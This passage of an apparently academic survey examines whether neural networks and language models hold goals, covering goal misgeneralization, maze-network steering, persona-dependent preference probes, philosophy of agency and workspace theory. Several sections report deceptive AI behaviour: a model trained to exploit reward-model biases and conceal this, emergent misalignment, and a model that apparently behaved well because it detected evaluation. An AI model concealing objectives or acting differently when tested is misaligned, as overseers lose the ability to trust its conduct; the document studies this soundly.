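Langosco and colleagues found that agents made the mistake less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that even limited variety helped. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. Only the position of the coins changed, so neither the rule that coins earn reward nor the network's design determined what the agents learned to pursue.

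The experiment doesn't show that the agents represented the end of the level as an outcome. An agent with a fixed habit of moving right would behave in much the same way, and would be no more of an optimiser than the image classifier.

### A target inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internals of a similar agent, a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

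The network's choice between the cheese and the corner depended on the maze. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two divided at some square. Always predicting that the network would go to the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. A network that only minimised the length of its route would ignore straight-line distance, so the sight of nearby cheese seems to have activated the network's pursuit of it.

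About halfway through the network, the researchers found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the dividing square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. They also set one chosen activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, and the network often moved towards the part of the maze corresponding to that activation's position.

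Editing the channels gave only partial control over the network. The network did not go to some of the edited targets, just as it did not go to some real cheese, and moving the cheese redirected it more reliably than editing all 11 channels did. Other circuits must therefore also carry the cheese's position.

These edits changed where the network represented the cheese as being, but not its tendency to approach that place, so they were more like creating an illusion of cheese than changing an appetite. The experiment is good evidence that a represented target steers behaviour. To change the goal itself, the researchers would have had to make the network approach something else while it still represented the cheese correctly.

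### Objectives that researchers planted

Nobody knows what an ordinary network pursues. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a particular objective and then asking other people to find it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes one such exercise from earlier that year, in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement, and it had been trained to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues released an open copy of the model so that others could test auditing methods on it.

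The J-lens gives some evidence from inside a model by listing concepts that the model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to appease the biases of reward models. In a model disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

Words like these are useful clues for an auditor, but they don't identify a goal. A model could represent "bias" because it recognises a bias it is about to avoid. Showing that the representation encodes a goal would require changing it and seeing the model start to pursue a different outcome. Planted objectives show that weights can hold a hidden objective when someone trains them to, but they are little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one.

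### Preferences that change with the persona

A language model can write as many different characters, or personas, and its apparent preferences change with them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked whether each persona has its own internal machinery for preferring things. They repeatedly gave models two tasks and let them choose which to do. From the choices, they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model picks it. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the residual stream at the end of the prompt:

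$$\hat{\mu}=w^{\top}x+b.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{\mu}$ is the predicted utility and $w$ is what the paper calls the preference vector. On new tasks, the predicted utilities correlated with the measured ones at about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. Probes trained on a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a task is about, did worse.

The vector also affected Gemma's choices between two tasks. The researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they went from subtracting the vector for a task to adding it, the chance that Gemma chose that task rose from about 1 to 99 per cent. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

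Gilg and colleagues then prompted Gemma to adopt an evil persona. They used 500 pairs of harmful and benign tasks, each with a response already written. On average, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 lower than the benign ones under the default Assistant persona and 1.15 higher under the evil persona. The text-encoding baseline scored the harmful tasks lower under both. The evil persona evidently represents the tasks it favours along a direction that the researchers had found using only the Assistant's choices.

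The sharing between personas is incomplete. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. The Assistant's probe predicted them at 0.24, which is weak but better than using the Assistant's utilities as the prediction. Steering shifted the choices of all six personas tested in Gemma, but the same methods had no comparable effect in Qwen. Almost nothing transferred between Qwen's default Assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to compress its preferences into shared directions, while a larger one can keep them separate.

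Gemma's weights were the same under every prompted persona. A complete description of a language model's weights would therefore give a rule for how its preferences depend on the context, rather than a single list of preferences.

### One lasting goal or many tendencies

Several findings together would show that a system has one lasting goal.

- It works towards the same outcome under different prompts and personas.
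- It finds another way when someone blocks its usual one.
- Editing one internal representation redirects it towards the same new outcome in all these settings.
- It keeps pursuing the outcome when instructions or rewards favour something else.

The maze network fails on the first point, because it switches between going to the cheese and going to the corner. On the third point, pushing along Gemma's preference vector affects every persona, but in open-ended conversations it made the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian. The personas share a mechanism for favouring things, but they favour different things.

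On some views, a single underlying agent wears all of a model's personas as masks. Gilg and colleagues point out that, if so, probes trained on several personas might have converged on that agent's preferences, but they found no clear sign of this. They searched for linear directions that predict choices between tasks, so they could have missed an underlying goal that rarely affects such choices. Still, anyone who attributes one hidden goal to these models needs positive evidence, and the fact that the same weights produce all the personas isn't enough.

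### Goals without inner representations

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to attribute goals to a system without examining its internal workings. He called it the intentional stance, which means treating the system as having beliefs and desires because this helps predict what it will do. Chandaria and colleagues cite his view that people have evolved to take this stance towards anything that seems to act rationally.

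Interpretationists judge whether a system has a mind by how well attributing mental states to it predicts its behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes Goldstein and Lederman's version, in which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. A good attribution is accurate, covers a lot of behaviour and is fairly simple. Representationalists accept these criteria but also want to find an inner state with the right content and effects. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) accordingly investigates internal representations and dispositions to act separately.

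The intentional stance can correctly identify the CoinRun agent's goal from its behavior alone. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predict its behavior on the training levels equally well, but only the second predicts what it does when the coin is moved. An interpretationist can also attribute goals to a system that behaves like an agent in every situation but contains no representation of an outcome, such as an enormous lookup table, while a representationalist will deny that it has any.

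Some people think the behavioural standard is too easy to meet. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, raises this objection with the example of a Roomba robot vacuum. One could predict the Roomba's behaviour quite well by saying that it wants a clean floor and believes there is a wall ahead. An interpretationist can reply that a simpler mechanical description predicts the behaviour just as well, so attributing desires and beliefs to the Roomba adds little.

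The stance is weak in practice because people see only some of a system's behaviour. The teams in the 2025 audit studied a model that had learned in training to conceal its objective. In such cases, several goals may fit everything observed so far but lead to different behaviour in the situations that matter most. Examining the system's internals can narrow the choice before those situations arise. Behaviour remains the final check, though, because a supposed goal representation that never influences what a system does is not functioning as a goal.

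### Which system is the agent

Agency, in the sense of goal-directed control over time, requires more than a goal. An agent acts, observes the result and adjusts its next action to get closer to the goal. A thermostat does this in a minimal way, so agency in this sense comes in degrees, depending on the variety of obstacles the system can overcome. With language models, it is also hard to say what is in control.

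In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that the things people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. To identify these quasi-agents, he asks whether each candidate processes the conversation, persists through it, has coherent apparent beliefs and desires, has the ones people attribute to it, and forms a unified system. The table includes his main candidates and three others.

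| Candidate | What it supplies | What it lacks as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model (architecture and weights) | Dispositions to respond | It does nothing until a computer runs it |
| One forward pass | Scores for the next token | It ends before its output can affect an input |
| A physical instance (hardware running the model) | The actual computation | It may serve many conversations, or only part of one |
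| A virtual instance (one model in one conversation) | A loop from outputs to later inputs | Its character can change partway through |
| A thread (a conversation that passes between models) | Continuity when the model changes | Its internal states don't carry over |
| A persona | Fairly coherent preferences | It needs a running model to act |
| The model with its scaffold | Memory, tools and effects on the world | Its parts can store conflicting goals |

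Chalmers rejects the model because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently across conversations. He rejects the hardware because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, and each server also handles other people's conversations. According to Chandaria and colleagues, he settled in 2026 on virtual instances for conversations with a single model and threads for those in which several models take turns.

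Beckmann and Butlin accept virtual instances but argue against threads, based on how attention works. A model stores keys and values for earlier tokens in a cache, and these carry information such as a planned rhyme. Suppose one model's cache carries a plan to end a line with "rabbit", and the software switches to a different model after "His hunger". The second model can't use that cache, so it processes the text again with its own weights and may end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation has successive minds rather than one.

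The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that even when the model stays the same, consecutive forward passes share only a transcript and the same abstract weights. He thinks this is too little for a continuing subject, so the character that users seem to meet is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the passes share far more. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction at token 101 can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

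But the same model can rebuild all of this from the transcript, and Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that this routinely happens when a conversation moves between servers. The dispute is about whether continuity requires an unbroken causal process or only a reliable reconstruction. Reconstruction is enough for control over time, because if the rebuilt states still steer the line towards "rabbit", the move has preserved everything about the plan that affects the outcome.

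### Personas as bearers of goals

A virtual instance can change character mid-conversation, for instance when a user tricks it into abandoning its usual rules. Its preferences may then reverse even though the model and the conversation are the same. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take two further candidates seriously, which tie a mind to a persona within a virtual instance or to a persona of the model as a whole.

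These proposals hold only if personas are more than descriptions that readers impose on text. Some evidence that they are comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it express malicious views on unrelated subjects. Researchers traced this to directions in the model's activations that correspond to traits, and they could increase or reduce the malice by steering along those directions.

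The characters a model can play also seem to form an orderly space. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Christina Lu and colleagues, who had three models answer questions in 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and librarian, and averaged the activations for each role. Four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 19 directions in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the direction of greatest variation ran from the default assistant to characters quite unlike it.

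In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reach a similar conclusion using Dennett's idea of real patterns, which are regularities that are real because they support prediction. They argue that characters can have minds. A persona with stable internal causes would satisfy both views, but neither argument implies that a persona is an agent without a running model that can act on its preferences.

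### The Assistant's point of view

The default persona comes from post-training, which follows general training on text prediction and changes the model's weights but not its architecture. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a model before and after post-training and reports that the J-space acquires the Assistant's "point of view". While the post-trained model is still reading a user's message, the J-lens shows the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety.

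The J-space also contains signs that the model is monitoring its own output. The lens showed "fictional" when the model played a character other than Claude, "BUT" when the experimenters began its reply with words that went against its preferences, and "damn" when it failed to follow an instruction to suppress a thought.

These observations suggest that the Assistant's perspective can remain active while the model plays someone else, so a new persona may not simply replace the last. They don't contradict Gilg and colleagues' results, because a model can represent a role as fictional and still value tasks as that role would. The model's representation of a role as fictional could also just be a classification of the text. To show that the Assistant keeps its own goals during a role, researchers would have to find that those goals influence what the character does.

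A training experiment gives stronger evidence that J-space contents can steer behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect, a method they call counterfactual reflection training. The training never rewarded ethical behaviour in the uninterrupted task, yet the model behaved better there. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing these representations undid most of the improvement.

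The J-space can also restrain a model's behaviour for less reassuring reasons. In some tests, it contained words such as "fake", apparently because the model had detected that it was being evaluated. Ablating these representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour. In those cases, anyone who inferred the model's goals from its good conduct in the test would have been wrong.

### What the scaffold adds

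A chat model's loop ends when the user stops replying, but a scaffold can keep the loop running. The scaffold provides memory, tools and repeated turns through ordinary code, so an engineer can tell from the design that the system has them.

A scaffold can also preserve a goal when the model is replaced. Suppose an agent organising a conference keeps its objective and a list of finished tasks in a file. Halfway through, the operator replaces the model with another company's. If the new model reads the file and books the remaining rooms, the project has continued, even though the cache, the weights and perhaps the persona are different. If the operator instead keeps the model but changes the objective in the file to cancelling the conference, the same model may start undoing its earlier work. In a case like this, the system that pursues the goal over days is the model together with its scaffold.

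The scaffold's code guarantees that the model receives the objective stored in a file, but the model's learned computation determines whether and how that objective affects its decisions. A model might read the objective and follow a habit from training instead.

Explicit machinery can sometimes supply what training fails to produce. Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cognition Lives*, built a small system that had to divide a limited number of reasoning steps among problems. Each problem was worth 1 or 8 points. They gave the part that decides when to stop access to these stakes and trained the whole system, but the number of steps it spent had practically no correlation with the stakes (−0.01). They then added a hand-written rule, which chooses the number of steps $n$ that maximises

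$$\hat{s}\,\hat{p}(\text{success}\mid n)-\lambda n,$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the estimated stake, $\hat{p}$ is the estimated chance of success and $\lambda$ is the cost of a step. If one more step raises the chance of success by 0.2 and costs 0.5, it is worth taking for a problem worth 8, where the gain is 1.6, but not for a problem worth 1. With this rule, the correlation rose to 0.79 and the system earned considerably more than one that considered only difficulty.

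Arrabal-Campos and colleagues assigned the stakes at random, so nothing in a problem's content indicated its value. Information about the stakes did not help solve the problems, and they found that training had discarded much of it. In ordinary text, importance and content are usually related, but the researchers did not test whether a network would learn to use value in that case. The result is a reason not to assume that training will produce every useful control function, but it does not show that such functions always need separate code.

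### Language agents and workspace theory

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, use scaffolds to argue that a global workspace is easy to build. They discuss language agents, which store beliefs, desires and plans as sentences and use a language model to process them. They hold that, if global workspace theory is right, a system is conscious when it meets four conditions. Three are close to Butlin and colleagues' requirements: parallel modules, competition to enter the workspace through a bottleneck (influenced partly by what the workspace already holds), and broadcast. The other is that the workspace maintains and manipulates its contents, including in ways that make them more coherent.

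This list is more permissive than Butlin and colleagues' in two respects. It doesn't limit how much the workspace can hold, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would still be conscious. It also doesn't require broadcast to every module, since adding a module that only sends information would not make a conscious system unconscious.

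Their example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records what it observes in a long text file, retrieves entries that are recent, important and relevant, and uses GPT-3.5 to draw conclusions and plan the next day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think these agents fall short because everything goes into the same file, so nothing has to compete to get in, and because there are no clearly separate modules.

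They then propose a redesign that leaves the language model untouched. It has separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. A function regularly selects 50 items, for example the 10 most salient perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that score highest for importance, relevance and recency. Only these can enter the central workspace, which forms plans, chooses actions and sends results back to every module except perception. They conclude that this system would meet all four conditions.

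Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider two objections. One is that a network of perhaps five to ten neurons could nearly meet the conditions, and nobody thinks it would be conscious. The other is that the theory explains which information is conscious within a person but may not explain which systems are conscious. They reply that both objections assume some further requirement, and that language agents have or could easily get the obvious candidates, such as thought, agency or a point of view. This reply is hard to assess until someone says what the requirement is. The dispute matters less for the functional claim, since a tiny network could have a simple workspace without experiences.

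The functional claim has a different problem. The three modules may be calls to one language model with different prompts. The modules in He and Wu's story-reading model did not divide the work, and these may not either. A language agent's belief module could produce the same text that the underlying model would have written without the workspace's input.

Researchers could test this more easily in a language agent than in a transformer, because the agent's workspace contains readable sentences. They could replace "I want to open a café" with "I want to leave town" and keep the agent's beliefs the same. If the workspace shares its contents across the system, the planning module should look for train times, and the agent should stop treating a notice about cheap premises as important. If only the final action changes, the sentence is acting as an instruction to one part of the system.

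### Base models and deployed systems

*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (Tait, 2026) compares models with the systems built around them. It derives six markers from workspace theory, rates how strongly the evidence supports each one, and gives a confidence level for each rating. The ratings for OpenAI's GPT models were as follows.

| Marker | Base model | With tools and memory |
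|---|---|---|
| Shared state that several processes read and write | Partial, low confidence | Partial |
| Several independent producers and consumers | Partial, low confidence | No separate rating |
| Selection of what gets in | Partial, low confidence | Partial, high confidence |
| Limited capacity | Weak, high confidence | No separate rating |
| Persistence with controlled updating | Absent, high confidence | Partial, high confidence |
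| Selection of contents and actions by goals | Absent, high confidence | Partial, medium confidence |

The deployed system does better mainly on persistence and goals. Software runs the tools the model requests and returns the results for the next step, and a memory feature keeps information between conversations. Tait found even stronger evidence in five designs that combine language models with an explicit shared workspace, as expected, since their designers were trying to build what the markers describe.

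Tait's ratings for GPT rely on public documentation and the assumption that it is a standard transformer, since OpenAI doesn't disclose its internals. Tait's rubric also allows evidence from causal experiments, but Tait used none to rate GPT and Claude. Without such evidence, the confident verdict that goals are "absent" in base models is questionable. Tait bases it on the architecture having no explicit goal state apart from the prompt, but a trained model could still have learned to represent goals and use them to select what it does, as the preference vector and the results of reflection training suggest for other post-trained models.

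The higher rating with tools and memory also needs checking. Under Tait's rubric, merely rereading a long history should not count as persistence, and a memory feature that pastes old notes into the prompt comes close to that. To earn the rating, the system should keep a relevant note through distractions, revise it when new evidence arrives, and perform worse if someone corrupts it. The documentation shows that the notes are available, but only running the system with altered notes can show whether it uses them this way.
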